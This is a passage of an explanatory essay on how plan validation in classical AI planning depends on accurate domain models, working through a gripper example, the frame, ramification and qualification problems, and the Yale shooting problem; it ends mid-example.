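# How plan certificates depend on the accuracy of the action model

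## What does a validated plan prove?

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a planner takes a description of a starting situation, a goal and the available actions, and returns a plan, which is an ordered list of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The field grew out of work in the 1960s on Shakey, an early mobile robot. *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2017) lists space exploration, machine tool calibration and urban traffic control among the field's applications.

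Most planners are general-purpose programs that read the details of a particular domain, such as parcels, satellites or traffic lights, from a separate file called the domain model. It lists the facts that can hold, the available actions, and each action's preconditions (what it requires) and effects (what it changes). People usually write domain models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee drew up for a planning competition in 1998. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) describes the language as intended to express the "physics" of a domain. Someone has to write that description, however, and leaving out a line usually triggers no error message.

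A validator is a program that runs a plan through the domain model and accepts it if every step applies and the goal holds at the end. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025), in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, note that this check takes polynomial time for a classical plan, while finding one is PSPACE-hard in general (nobody knows a fast method that works on every problem). A plan that passes serves as its own certificate, because anyone with the model can repeat the check without trusting the planner. Katz and colleagues recommend the check even for planners with provably sound algorithms, since the code may still have bugs.

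### States, actions and plans

Classical planning, the simplest form of the problem, can be described with sets. Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, start from a finite set $F$ of facts. Many of these are fluents, facts whose truth can change over time, such as "the gripper is free". A state $s$ is the set of facts that hold at some moment. Any fact not in $s$ is false in that state, a convention called the closed-world assumption.

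An action consists of four sets of facts, $a = (pre^+, pre^-, eff^+, eff^-)$. The first two are the facts that must be true and the facts that must be false beforehand. The last two are the facts that the action adds and the facts that it deletes. The action is applicable in $s$ exactly when

$pre^+ \subseteq s$ and $pre^- \cap s = \emptyset$,

and applying it produces the successor state

$s' = (s \setminus eff^-) \cup eff^+$.

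An action's deletions take effect before its additions, so a fact in both sets ends up true. Facts in neither set keep their previous values. This is the inertia assumption, which is easy to miss because it isn't written in any domain file.

A planning problem consists of the domain model, an initial state $s_I$, and a set $g$ of goal facts. A plan is a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with states $s_0, \dots, s_n$, where $s_0 = s_I$, each $a_i$ is applicable in $s_{i-1}$ and produces $s_i$, and $g \subseteq s_n$.

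### Two balls and one gripper

A standard teaching example has a robot carry balls from one room to another. Helmert, in *An Introduction to PDDL*, gives the robot two arms; with a single gripper the domain is smaller still, and three actions suffice:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?b - ball ?x - room)
  :precondition (and (at ?b ?x) (robot-at ?x) (free))
  :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (at ?b ?x)) (not (free))))

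(:action move
  :parameters (?x ?y - room)
  :precondition (robot-at ?x)
  :effect (and (robot-at ?y) (not (robot-at ?x))))

(:action drop
  :parameters (?b - ball ?x - room)
  :precondition (and (holding ?b) (robot-at ?x))
  :effect (and (at ?b ?x) (free) (not (holding ?b))))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables, and a `not` inside an effect marks a deletion. Filling in the variables with two balls and two rooms gives the concrete actions, such as pick(ball1, A), and nine facts: two for the robot's position, two for each ball's position, two for what the gripper holds, and `free`.

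Initially the robot and both balls are in room A and the gripper is free. The goal is at(ball1, B) and at(ball2, B). A correct plan has seven steps, and a validator checks it like this:

| Step | Action | Preconditions, all true beforehand | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | robot-at(A), at(ball1, A), at(ball2, A), free |
| 1 | pick(ball1, A) | at(ball1, A), robot-at(A), free | robot-at(A), at(ball2, A), holding(ball1) |
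| 2 | move(A, B) | robot-at(A) | robot-at(B), at(ball2, A), holding(ball1) |
| 3 | drop(ball1, B) | holding(ball1), robot-at(B) | robot-at(B), at(ball1, B), at(ball2, A), free |
| 4 | move(B, A) | robot-at(B) | robot-at(A), at(ball1, B), at(ball2, A), free |
| 5 | pick(ball2, A) | at(ball2, A), robot-at(A), free | robot-at(A), at(ball1, B), holding(ball2) |
| 6 | move(A, B) | robot-at(A) | robot-at(B), at(ball1, B), holding(ball2) |
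| 7 | drop(ball2, B) | holding(ball2), robot-at(B) | robot-at(B), at(ball1, B), at(ball2, B), free |

Both goal facts are in the last state, so the validator accepts.

VAL, the planning community's standard validator, follows essentially this procedure. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe how it checks that each action's preconditions hold in the current state, removes the action's delete effects and then adds its add effects to get the next state, and checks that the final state satisfies the goal. They first built the tool for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans.

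Nine facts allow $2^9 = 512$ states, including some in which ball 1 is in both rooms and some in which the robot is nowhere. From the initial state above, the three actions can reach only 16 of them, all sensible. The formalism has no rule against a ball being in two places. Such states are unreachable only because the effects pair each addition with the right deletion, and one mistake in an effect can make them reachable.

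### The certificate is a conditional

What the validator has established is this: if the domain model, the initial state and the goal are accurate, then the seven-step plan puts both balls in room B. The check covers the whole inference from the "if" to the "then" and no part of the "if" itself. (It doesn't show that seven steps is the minimum either. That happens to be true, since each ball needs a pick and a drop and the robot must cross three times, but proving a plan optimal is in general a PSPACE-complete problem.)

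The "if" contains at least six things that the validator takes on trust.

1. The preconditions are complete. In the model a pick needs the robot and the ball in the same room and a free gripper. If a real pick also needs a ball that isn't wet, the check takes no account of it.
2. The effects are right. Every drop in room B leaves the ball in room B, and none of the balls rolls back out through the door.
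3. The initial facts are true, and still true when the robot starts. Somebody may have moved ball 2 since the sensor reading.
4. The goal wording captures what somebody wants. Here it constrains two facts in the final state and leaves the rest open, so a plan that knocked over a lamp on the way would pass as well. Even the "safety constraints" in the 1998 PDDL manual bind only at the end: a plan may break one halfway through, provided the condition holds again when the plan finishes.
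5. Whatever the initial state leaves out is false. The gripper problem lists four facts and makes the other five false by omission, which does no harm there. Suppose, however, that `move` had the negative precondition that the door is not locked. The plan would then pass whenever nobody had written down that the door was locked.
6. Whatever an action's effects leave out stays put. Ball 2 is available at step 5 only because nothing in steps 1 to 4 mentions it. The rule is convenient and in the real world often false, and the trouble of stating it properly goes by the name of the frame problem.

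According to Katz and colleagues, classical planning also assumes a known initial state, deterministic actions, full observability and actions that take no time. Richer languages relax some of these assumptions, but their models contain more that can be wrong. Howey and colleagues extended VAL to quantities that change continuously and applied it to operations planning for the Mars lander Beagle 2. A plan had to keep the battery above a critical charge while solar power flowed in and instruments drew power out, so the validator had to solve differential equations to check the condition over a whole interval. This check is much harder than a few subset tests, and it still assumes that the equations for the battery are correct.

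### Errors in two directions

A domain model can be wrong by allowing too much or too little. *Validating Domains and Plans for Temporal Planning*, by Cimatti, Micheli and Roveri, lists forgotten necessary conditions and overly strict constraints among the common errors people make when writing models for planning with time.

A permissive error allows spurious plans, which are valid in the model but fail in reality. Suppose the author of the gripper domain leaves `(robot-at ?x)` out of the preconditions of `drop`. This plan is then valid: pick(ball1, A), drop(ball1, B), pick(ball2, A), drop(ball2, B). It has four steps, the robot never leaves room A, and a planner that minimises length will return it instead of the correct plan. Work on repairing domain models calls such a plan negative, or blacklisted. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives each one a failure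 index, the position of the action that should have been impossible. Here the index is 2, because the robot can pick up ball 1 in room A but cannot drop it in room B while still in room A.

A restrictive error makes the model reject plans that work in reality. Suppose the author adds `(free)` to the preconditions of `move`, perhaps out of caution about driving with a load. The validator now rejects the correct seven-step plan at step 2, because the gripper is holding ball 1. No other plan works under this model either, because no ball can leave its room. A planner that searches exhaustively will report that no plan exists, and it may supply an unsolvability certificate, which is checkable evidence that the model admits no plan. The certificate would be correct for the model, even though the real robot can carry out the seven-step plan.

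A restrictive error tends to show up during planning, when the planner finds no plan or an oddly roundabout one, though an unwary user may simply believe the result. A permissive error does not show up until somebody runs the plan. Bercher and colleagues describe the same two consequences, plans that would work but that the model cannot generate and plans that do not work in the real world, and warn that in the extreme case incorrect models can become a safety problem.

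The same mistake can also make one model too permissive and another too restrictive. Suppose `drop` fails to delete `(holding ?b)`. In the domain above, this makes the model too permissive. Ball 1 is still in the gripper in the model after the first drop, so the model accepts plans that drop the same ball again in the other room. But if the domain had no "free" fact and `pick` instead required that "the robot is not holding ball 1 and not holding ball 2", the same omission would block every pick after the first, and the two-ball problem would have no solution. Counting missing lines therefore isn't enough to tell whether a given plan will work in the world, because that depends on how the whole model relates to the world.

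### What a better checker adds

Validators can have bugs too. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) compared VAL with INVAL, a validator written to follow the definition of PDDL closely, and found faults in both. VAL could confuse two facts that had the same letters but different spacing, so it allowed an action that needed `(P OA OB)` when the state contained only `(P O AOB)`. They used this bug to construct incorrect plans that VAL would accept. VAL also crashed on 111 instances from past planning competitions. INVAL could run forever on domains with circular type dependencies. The competition benchmarks had not exposed VAL's false acceptance or INVAL's endless loop.

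Their remedy was to write the meaning of a large fragment of PDDL in the logic of Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover, and to prove that an executable checker matches it. Here is the final theorem in its original notation:

`check_plan P πs = Inr () ⟷ wf_problem P ∧ valid_plan P πs`

The left side means that the checker accepts plan πs for problem P. The right side requires P to be well-formed, for example that every predicate in it is declared and takes arguments of the right type. It also requires πs to transform the initial state into one that satisfies the goal, by the definitions given earlier. The proof covers both directions, so the checker accepts a plan exactly when both conditions hold. The checker also runs at speeds comparable to VAL's, which is impressive for verified software.

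When this checker is given the gripper domain with the faulty `drop`, the theorem implies that it must accept the four-step plan that never leaves room A. The file is well-formed, the plan meets every precondition in it, and the plan's last state contains both goal facts. Both sides of the theorem's equivalence refer to the problem P rather than to the world, so no strengthening of the proof can add the missing precondition.

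The proof removes doubt about whether the validator's code matches the written semantics. Abdulaziz and Lammich acknowledge that it does not cover the parser that reads the file or the command-line program around the checker. The semantics must also be the intended one, and to support this they offer theorems and a definition short enough to read (about 50 lines for plan validity, against 224 in VAL). Howey and colleagues made a related point about planners in 2004, that a soundness proof is relative to its authors' formulation of the semantics.

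Later work has extended the method to plans whose actions take time. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) gives a verified validator for these plans, and *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends verification to the claim that no such plan exists. Both are useful because overlapping actions make errors hard to spot by eye. Even so, a verified proof of unsolvability for the gripper domain with the over-cautious `move` would be correct for that model but would still mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the balls could be moved.

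Cimatti and colleagues separate plan validation, which takes the model as given, from domain validation, which looks for flaws in the model. For domain validation, a modeller needs information from outside the model file, even if it is only an expectation about what the robot should be able to do.

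## How does a model say what an action leaves unchanged?

Under the inertia assumption, ball 2 stays in room A until the robot comes back for it. A domain file does not need to state this assumption, but AI researchers took about twenty years to find a good way to state it in logic. Their attempts show what a modeller commits to by leaving a fact out of an action's effects.

### Frame axioms

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy reaches its goal. They also described a simpler one, the Missouri program, which only checks proofs that a person supplies and then acts on them. Its motto was "Show me", and it is recognisably an ancestor of the plan validator.

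McCarthy and Hayes used the situation calculus, a form of first-order logic (logic with "for all" and "there exists") that treats situations as objects. Every fluent takes a situation as its last argument, and $do(a, s)$ is the situation that results from doing action $a$ in situation $s$. McCarthy and Hayes wrote $result$, but $do$ is a common later notation. So $at(ball1, A, s)$ can be true while $at(ball1, A, do(pick(ball1, A), s))$ is false.

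In McCarthy and Hayes's example, one person looks up another's number in the telephone book and dials it. Four of the seven premises are that the caller has a telephone book, the caller has a telephone, the other person has an entry in the book, and the other person is at home. The other three are that the object the caller dials on is a telephone, that looking up a number gives the caller the number, and that dialling the number of somebody who is at home starts a conversation. These premises don't prove that the two people end up talking, because they don't rule out that looking up the number makes the telephone disappear or sends the other person out of the house. To repair the proof, McCarthy and Hayes had to add that after the caller looks up the number, the caller still has the telephone and the other person is still at home. They called this addition "quite ad hoc".

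A frame axiom is a statement that a particular action leaves a particular fluent unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes noted that with $n$ actions and $m$ fluents, we might have to write down $mn$ frame axioms. This is the frame problem.

The gripper domain shows how fast the number of non-effects grows. With two balls and two rooms, there are ten concrete actions (four picks, four drops and two moves, leaving out moves from a room to itself) and nine facts, which makes 90 action-fact pairs. Each pick or drop changes three facts and each move changes two, so 28 of the pairs are effects. The other 62 are non-effects, and a logical description must account for every one of them.

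| Balls | Actions | Facts | Effects | Non-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 28 | 62 |
| 10 | 42 | 33 | 124 | 1,262 |
| 100 | 402 | 303 | 1,204 | 120,602 |

For $n$ balls there are $12n + 4$ effects and $12n^2 + 6n + 2$ non-effects. The number of axioms needed for the non-effects doubles if the author writes separate axioms for a fact that stays true and a fact that stays false. Brachman and Levesque (2005) count this way in their lecture slides *Actions* and get roughly $2 \times A \times F$ axioms for $A$ actions and $F$ fluents.

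Variables greatly reduce the number of frame axioms, because a single axiom can cover every ball ("moving leaves the position of any ball unchanged"). With variables, the whole domain needs only ten frame axioms, against eight lines of effects in the PDDL file. But the number of axioms multiplies again when the domain gains new kinds of action and fact. If the robot can also paint balls, the PDDL file needs two more effect lines, one to add the new colour and one to delete the old. Eight more frame axioms are needed: three because picking, dropping and moving don't change a ball's colour, four because painting changes none of the four older kinds of fact, and one because painting a ball doesn't change the colours of the others.

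Frame axioms are tedious, but forgetting one does not lead to a certificate for a plan that fails. Without the axiom, the logic leaves the later value of the fluent it covers open, so any proof that needs that value fails. A plan that would have worked may then go without a certificate.

### The STRIPS answer

McCarthy and Hayes had already suggested attaching a set of fluents to a "frame", describing each action only by the fluents it changes, and presuming the rest unchanged. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson took a similar approach in 1971 with STRIPS, which planned for the robot Shakey. STRIPS kept a database of what was true and edited it whenever it simulated an action. Each action had a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add, and whatever neither list mentioned stayed in the database.

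PDDL inherited this scheme as the successor-state formula. The eight effect lines are enough for any number of balls. The computation also takes little work, because with 100 balls a pick still changes three facts and a program can leave the other 300 unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives "sleeping dog" strategy as the usual name for this.

The formula works only on a complete state. If the robot knows only that ball 2 is in one room or the other, no single set of facts records what it knows, so the formula doesn't apply. The inertia assumption is also only implicit in how the formula edits sets. Logicians wanted to state it as an axiom that they could combine with other statements and use in proofs.

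### Making change as rare as possible

An axiom of persistence would have to state that facts persist unless there is a reason for them to change. In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so a rule has to list its exceptions in advance, and no list of exceptions to persistence is complete. For example, moving an object doesn't usually change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

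In the late 1970s and the 1980s several researchers developed non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can remove an old conclusion. McCarthy's version was circumscription. It picks out one predicate and keeps only the minimal models, meaning those ways of making all the axioms true in which the predicate applies to as little as possible. (He also used it for preconditions that nobody has listed.) For the frame problem he introduced a predicate $ab(f, e, s)$, to mean that fact $f$ is abnormal with respect to event $e$ in situation $s$, and a single axiom:

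$T(f, s) \wedge \neg ab(f, e, s) \rightarrow T(f, do(e, s))$

Here $T(f, s)$ means that $f$ is true in $s$, and the axiom holds for all facts, events and situations. A true fact therefore stays true through any event unless it is abnormal for that event. If circumscription makes abnormality as rare as the other axioms allow, facts should persist by default, without any frame axioms.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a tiny example, which became famous as the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while, and fires it at the person. Besides the axiom about persistence there are three others:

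1. The person is alive in the initial situation $S_0$.
2. After a load event the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when somebody shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and "alive" is abnormal with respect to that shot.

Call the situations after loading, waiting and shooting $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$. Everybody expects the person to be dead in $S_3$, and there is indeed a minimal model in which this happens. To build it, start at $S_0$ and work forwards:

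- Nothing makes "alive" abnormal with respect to loading, so assume that it is normal. The person is then alive in $S_1$, and axiom 2 makes the gun loaded there.
- Nothing makes either fact abnormal with respect to waiting, so both are still true in $S_2$.
- The gun is loaded when the shot comes, so axiom 3 forces one abnormality, "alive" with respect to shooting in $S_2$, and the person is dead in $S_3$.

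Now start at the other end and work backwards:

- Assume that "alive" is normal with respect to shooting in $S_2$.
- By axiom 3, read in reverse, the gun cannot have been loaded in $S_2$, because a loaded gun would have made "alive" abnormal.
- By axiom 2 the gun was loaded in $S_1$. It must therefore have stopped being loaded during the wait, which forces one abnormality, "loaded" with respect to waiting in $S_1$.
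- Everything else can be normal, so the person is alive in $S_3$.

| Situation | Built forwards | Built backwards |
|---|---|---|
| $S_0$ | alive | alive |
| $S_1$, after loading | alive, loaded | alive, loaded |
| $S_2$, after waiting | alive, loaded | alive |
| $S_3$, after shooting | dead, loaded | alive |
| The one abnormality | "alive", during the shot | "loaded", during the wait |

Every model has at least one abnormality. If the gun is still loaded in $S_2$, the shot produces one, and if it isn't, the wait has produced one. Each of the two models has exactly one, and the two abnormalities are different. Circumscription compares sets of abnormalities by inclusion, and neither set contains the other, so both models are minimal. The circumscribed axioms entail only what holds in both models, so they don't determine whether the person is alive or dead in $S_3$.

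(In the model built forwards the gun is still loaded after the shot. That is because no axiom mentions what firing does to the gun, so the fact persists. The example is about something else, but the omission is a neat specimen of its kind.)

Hanks and McDermott got the same two outcomes from Reiter's default logic and from McDermott's own non-monotonic logic, and again when they replaced the situation calculus with a different formalism for time. *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987) repeats their argument at greater length. They argued that the order of the assumptions matters, because people reason forwards in time and postpone abnormality as long as they can. The existing logics could not express this preference, which Yoav Shoham named chronological minimality. New logics soon could, but Hanks and McDermott thought the logic contributed little, because somebody now had to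 find the right preference for each problem on separate grounds before encoding it. The preference is also not always right. If several years had passed between the loading and the shot, they observed, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

Default logic was damaged less than it first seemed. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, points out that Hanks and McDermott had tested a default about the predicate $ab$, not the "frame default" that Raymond Reiter had proposed in 1980. Reiter's default applies to facts directly. It lets one conclude that a true fact is still true after an action if that can be consistently assumed. Later work on logic programming made the frame default usable, provided the author writes the effects of actions as one-way rules. The model built backwards needs axiom 3 in reverse, to infer from the victim's survival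 that the gun was unloaded. A one-way rule doesn't allow that inference, so the gun stays loaded after the wait.

### The successor state axiom

Other replies to the Yale problem avoided non-monotonic logic. The best known is Reiter's *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1991), whose subtitle begins "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". It uses ordinary first-order logic, and Brachman and Levesque set out the derivation, which is short enough to give in full.

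Take one fluent $F$ and collect everything the author has written about what makes it true and what makes it false. Let $P_F(a, s)$ be the condition under which action $a$ makes $F$ true in situation $s$, and $N_F(a, s)$ the condition under which $a$ makes it false. The effect axioms are then

(1) $P_F(a, s) \rightarrow F(do(a, s))$

(2) $N_F(a, s) \rightarrow \neg F(do(a, s))$

So far there is nothing about persistence. Now assume that these two conditions cover every way in which an action can change $F$:

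(3) $\neg F(s) \wedge F(do(a, s)) \rightarrow P_F(a, s)$

(4) $F(s) \wedge \neg F(do(a, s)) \rightarrow N_F(a, s)$

If $F$ went from false to true, an action that makes it true must have occurred, and if $F$ went from true to false, an action that makes it false must have occurred. These conditions restate the frame axioms, since (4) means that if $F$ was true and the action doesn't make it false, $F$ is still true.

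Suppose $F$ is true after $a$. If it was false before, (3) gives $P_F$. If it was true before, then $N_F$ cannot hold, because (2) would have made $F$ false. So either $P_F$ holds, or $F$ held and $N_F$ does not. Conversely, if $P_F$ holds then $F$ is true afterwards by (1), and if $F$ held and $N_F$ does not, it is still true by (4). Putting the two halves together gives the successor state axiom:

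$F(do(a, s)) \leftrightarrow P_F(a, s) \vee (F(s) \wedge \neg N_F(a, s))$

In words, $F$ holds after $a$ exactly when $a$ makes $F$ true, or $F$ already held and $a$ does not make it false. Recovering the original four axioms from this one also requires that no action makes $F$ both true and false.

For the gripper fluent "holding", the only action that makes it true is a pick of that ball and the only one that makes it false is a drop:

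$holding(b, do(a, s)) \leftrightarrow \exists x\,(a = pick(b, x)) \vee (holding(b, s) \wedge \neg\exists x\,(a = drop(b, x)))$

After pick(ball1, A), the left half of the condition is true, so the robot holds ball 1. After move(A, B), the left half is false, but the robot held the ball before and the action isn't a drop, so it still holds the ball. After drop(ball1, B), both halves are false, so it no longer does. At step 5 the robot picks up ball 2. The theory also includes unique-name axioms for actions, which establish that pick(ball2, A) and pick(ball1, A) are different actions. Without them, the two could be names for the same action.

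The gripper domain now needs four successor state axioms, one for each kind of fact, along with three precondition axioms and the unique names axioms. According to Brachman and Levesque, the length of each successor state axiom is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its fluent, which is usually small.

The result is the STRIPS formula stated for a single fact. A fact is in the successor state $s'$ exactly when it is in $eff^+$, or it was in $s$ and is not in $eff^-$. Unlike STRIPS, the logic also works when the initial situation is only partly known, and the assumption that the listed effects are all the effects is explicit in (3) and (4). Brachman and Levesque call this the completeness assumption.

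Now go back to the author who forgets that `drop` ends the holding. The condition $N_F$ is then never true, and the axiom becomes

$holding(b, do(a, s)) \leftrightarrow \exists x\,(a = pick(b, x)) \vee holding(b, s)$

From this it follows validly that a robot that once picks up a ball holds it forever. With hand-written frame axioms, forgetting the effect would have left open whether the robot still holds the ball. Under the completeness assumption, the same omission lets us prove that it does, which is false, and other proofs can build on that conclusion. Brachman and Levesque claim "no inadvertent omissions" as one benefit of generating the frame axioms automatically. That is right about the frame axioms, but omitting an effect now does more harm than it did when they were written by hand.

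### Moving a bag moves what is in it

Some effects are hard to list because they depend on what else is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot taking a cup from a cupboard, which also moves the spoon inside the cup. The difficulty of accounting for such indirect effects is called the ramification problem.

Suppose the gripper domain also has a bag, a fact `in(ball1, bag)`, and an action `carry` in which the robot takes the bag from one room to another. The obvious effects of `carry` are that the robot and the bag are in the new room and no longer in the old one. Ball 1 starts in the bag, and both are in room A. After `carry(bag, A, B)`, the model has the bag in room B and ball 1 still in the bag, but also still in room A, because no effect mentions the ball. If the goal is to have the bag in room B and ball 1 in room A, this one-step plan passes validation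 but is spurious, since the real ball moves with the bag. If the goal is to have ball 1 in room B, the validator rejects the plan even though it would work in reality.

PDDL offers two repairs. The author can give `carry` a conditional effect, so that for every ball in the bag the ball's location changes as well. This works, but every other action that moves a bag needs the same clause, and a bag inside another bag needs more than one clause can easily provide. The other repair is a derived predicate, a feature that arrived in the 2004 version of the language. The author gives a rule for computing one fact from others:

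```
(:derived (located ?o - thing ?x - room)
  (or (at ?o ?x)
      (exists (?c - bag)
        (and (in ?o ?c) (located ?c ?x)))))
```

An object is located in a room if it is there directly, or if it is in a bag that is located there. Packing a ball now deletes the ball's `at` fact and adds the `in` fact, and `carry` changes only the `at` fact of the bag. The validator recomputes `located` in every state by applying the rule until it yields no new facts. Inertia no longer applies to `located`, so it cannot go out of date, and the rule also handles bags inside other bags.

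Derived predicates are only a partial remedy. PDDL doesn't allow them in the effects of an action, so the modeler must decide once and for all which facts are basic and which follow from them. That is easy for a ball in a bag. But if two trolleys are coupled so that pushing either one moves the other, neither position is more basic, and the modeler has to invent a position for the pair. Some constraints also don't determine what follows from an action. If a shelf has room for one box and the robot pushes a second onto it, the first may fall off or the push may fail. "One box per shelf" is compatible with both, and in the second case it amounts to a hidden precondition. Most importantly, the rule for `located` covers only the cases the modeler thought of, such as bags, so the same problem recurs with a ball resting on a tray.

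### Changes that no action in the plan makes

The completeness assumption speaks only of actions, and so leaves no room for changes that come from elsewhere. In the gripper domain the successor state axiom for the position of ball 2 is

$at(ball2, A, do(a, s)) \leftrightarrow a = drop(ball2, A) \vee (at(ball2, A, s) \wedge a \neq pick(ball2, A))$

If a child carries ball 2 off while the robot is in room B, the model still has ball 2 in room A at step 5, because the child's action is not a value of $a$. Brachman and Levesque list this among the limits of the formalism, which does not allow hidden actions from outside, unnamed events, or two actions at once.

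Naming the outside events is a partial answer. The author can add an action $take(child, ball2)$ and mention it in the axiom. The model then gives the right result if the child takes the ball, but it doesn't specify whether the child will. For changes at known times, PDDL has had timed initial literals since 2004, which let the author record that a shop closes at six or that a satellite comes into view at noon. A validator can account for these changes exactly. But most of what other people do isn't on a timetable, and a domain file can't express that ball 2 will probably still be there.

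The longer a plan takes, the more likely it is that something the model treats as unchanged will change. The classical formalism leaves this out because the step from $s$ to $do(a, s)$ has no duration, so a plan that waits for a second and a plan that waits for a year lead to the same state. Hanks and McDermott's remark about the gun after several years applies to any plan with a long wait. Ball 2 will very likely stay put for the minute the robot needs to cross to room B and back, but it is less likely to stay put until next spring.

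### Is the frame problem solved?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". It notes that a full solution must also handle concurrent actions, uncertain effects, continuous change and indirect effects, but considers several existing solutions good enough for logic-based AI. This seems fair for the question McCarthy and Hayes asked, which was how to avoid writing $mn$ conditions. Nobody has to write them any more, and people can write PDDL files without knowing about the problem.

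These solutions make it possible to state briefly that an action changes nothing else, but whether that is true depends on the world being described. A validator that applies the successor-state formula uses only what is in the action file. If the file omits an effect, the formula still assigns a value to the affected fact, and the plan certificate relies on that value without distinguishing it from those the file's author considered. Lifschitz separately gave a condition under which STRIPS-style updates yield only true conclusions, and that condition is also a requirement on how the description relates to the world.

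I doubt that the old frame axioms were much safer in practice, even though they made the author consider each of the 62 non-effects. The axiom "carrying a bag leaves the position of every ball unchanged" looks harmless in a long list, and nobody would read a list of 120,602.

Philosophers took up the frame problem in a wider sense. Daniel Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs can update them after it acts so that they stay "roughly faithful to the world", and Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which of its beliefs to reconsider. Fodor argued that anything might turn out to be relevant, so no rule fixed in advance can determine where to stop looking. The usual reply, made by Drew McDermott in 1987, is that people also overlook consequences of their actions and manage well enough. Fodor answered that this leaves open how they decide what to ignore. Lormand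 (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regards the philosophers' objections as only superficially related to one another. A classical planner avoids Fodor's question because it only has to consider the fixed stock of facts and the fixed list of effects for each action in its file. The person who wrote the file had to decide what was relevant without a general rule.

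## Can everything that might stop an action be listed?

A real robot can meet all three preconditions of `pick` in the gripper domain and still fail to lift the ball because the ball is wet or stuck to the floor, or the gripper's motor has burnt out. An author can add these conditions to the file, but somebody will always think of another. John McCarthy named this the qualification problem and suspected that the frame problem might be a special case of it.

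*Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1977) gives a simple rule for boats. If things enter a boat, the boat travels to another point on the shore and the things get out, then they are at that second point. The rule is false as stated, since a rowboat may leak or have no oars. Adding those two conditions still doesn't cover a diesel boat whose exhaust stack is hit by a cow pat dropped by a passing hawk. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) adds that the rowboat's oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and must fit each other. Every added condition makes the rule harder to apply and still leaves it incomplete. The best-known example of an unlisted obstacle is a potato in a car's tailpipe that keeps the car from starting, which *Reasoning About Action II* (Ginsberg and Smith) also credits to McCarthy.

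McCarthy's 1980 paper also discusses a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. In McCarthy's story, someone suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle as stated neither includes a bridge nor rules one out. Once the person posing the puzzle has excluded bridges, the same person who suggested one proposes a helicopter, and then objects to the official solution because a sea monster might swallow the boat.

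Saul Amarel had written the puzzle as three digits, giving the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. A solution goes from 331 to 000 in eleven crossings. This notation cannot represent a bridge or a leak, and a PDDL domain likewise cannot represent anything outside its declared vocabulary. McCarthy commented that in a puzzle we may infer that nothing else is relevant, but on a real river bank we can only conjecture it.

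### Why a condition is missing from the file

Some conditions are missing from the action model because nobody has thought of them. Careful writing doesn't prevent these omissions, so the author learns of one only when, for example, an attempt to pick up a ball fails and somebody works out why.

An author may also leave out a known condition. Wet balls slip, for example, but the author may omit this if the balls in the building are always dry. Ginsberg and Smith give two general reasons for such omissions: there may be too many conditions to write down, and a program may not have time to check them all for every action it considers.

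Finally, the model's vocabulary may be unable to express the condition. None of the nine facts in the two-ball domain concerns wetness, so an author who learns that ball 1 is wet can't record it without adding a new predicate, `wet`. A ball wedged into a corner too tight for the robot's fingers is much harder to represent, because the model has rooms but no positions within a room. The author would have to add shapes and distances and then revise every action that moves something. Ginsberg and Smith explicitly set this difficulty aside, and the methods below don't remove it.

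### Assuming that nothing is wrong

McCarthy proposed writing that an action works unless something prevents it, and then conjecturing that nothing does. He admitted that the first statement, taken literally, is empty, since it amounts to saying that a tool works unless it doesn't. Circumscription supplies the conjecture by minimising a predicate, which in McCarthy's 1980 version was "prevents". In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984, published as a journal article in 1986), he replaced it with the abnormality predicate $ab$, which he also used for the frame problem. The arguments of $ab$ are aspects of things, so a bird that is abnormal in its ability to fly can still be normal in having feathers.

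Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem*, applies the idea to a robot that stacks blocks, and his axioms carry over to `pick` with little change:

$poss(pick(b,x),s) \leftrightarrow at(b,x,s) \wedge robotAt(x,s) \wedge free(s) \wedge \neg ab(graspable(b),s) \wedge \neg ab(working,s)$

The first three conditions are the old preconditions. The other two exclude anything wrong with the ball and anything wrong with the gripper, whatever it might be. The author then adds the obstacles that come to mind:

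$wet(b,s) \rightarrow ab(graspable(b),s)$

$glued(b,s) \rightarrow ab(graspable(b),s)$

$burntOut(s) \rightarrow ab(working,s)$

If $S_0$ is the initial situation of the two-ball problem, and we make $ab$ as rare as the axioms allow while letting the other predicates vary, the conclusions we can draw depend on what else the robot has learned.

- Suppose it has learned nothing more. There are models with no abnormality at all, so these are the minimal ones. In all of them ball 1 is neither wet nor glued, the motor is sound, and the robot can pick up ball 1.
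- Suppose it learns that ball 1 is wet. Every model now contains one abnormality, that of ball 1, and the minimal models contain no other. The robot can't pick up ball 1 but can still pick up ball 2.
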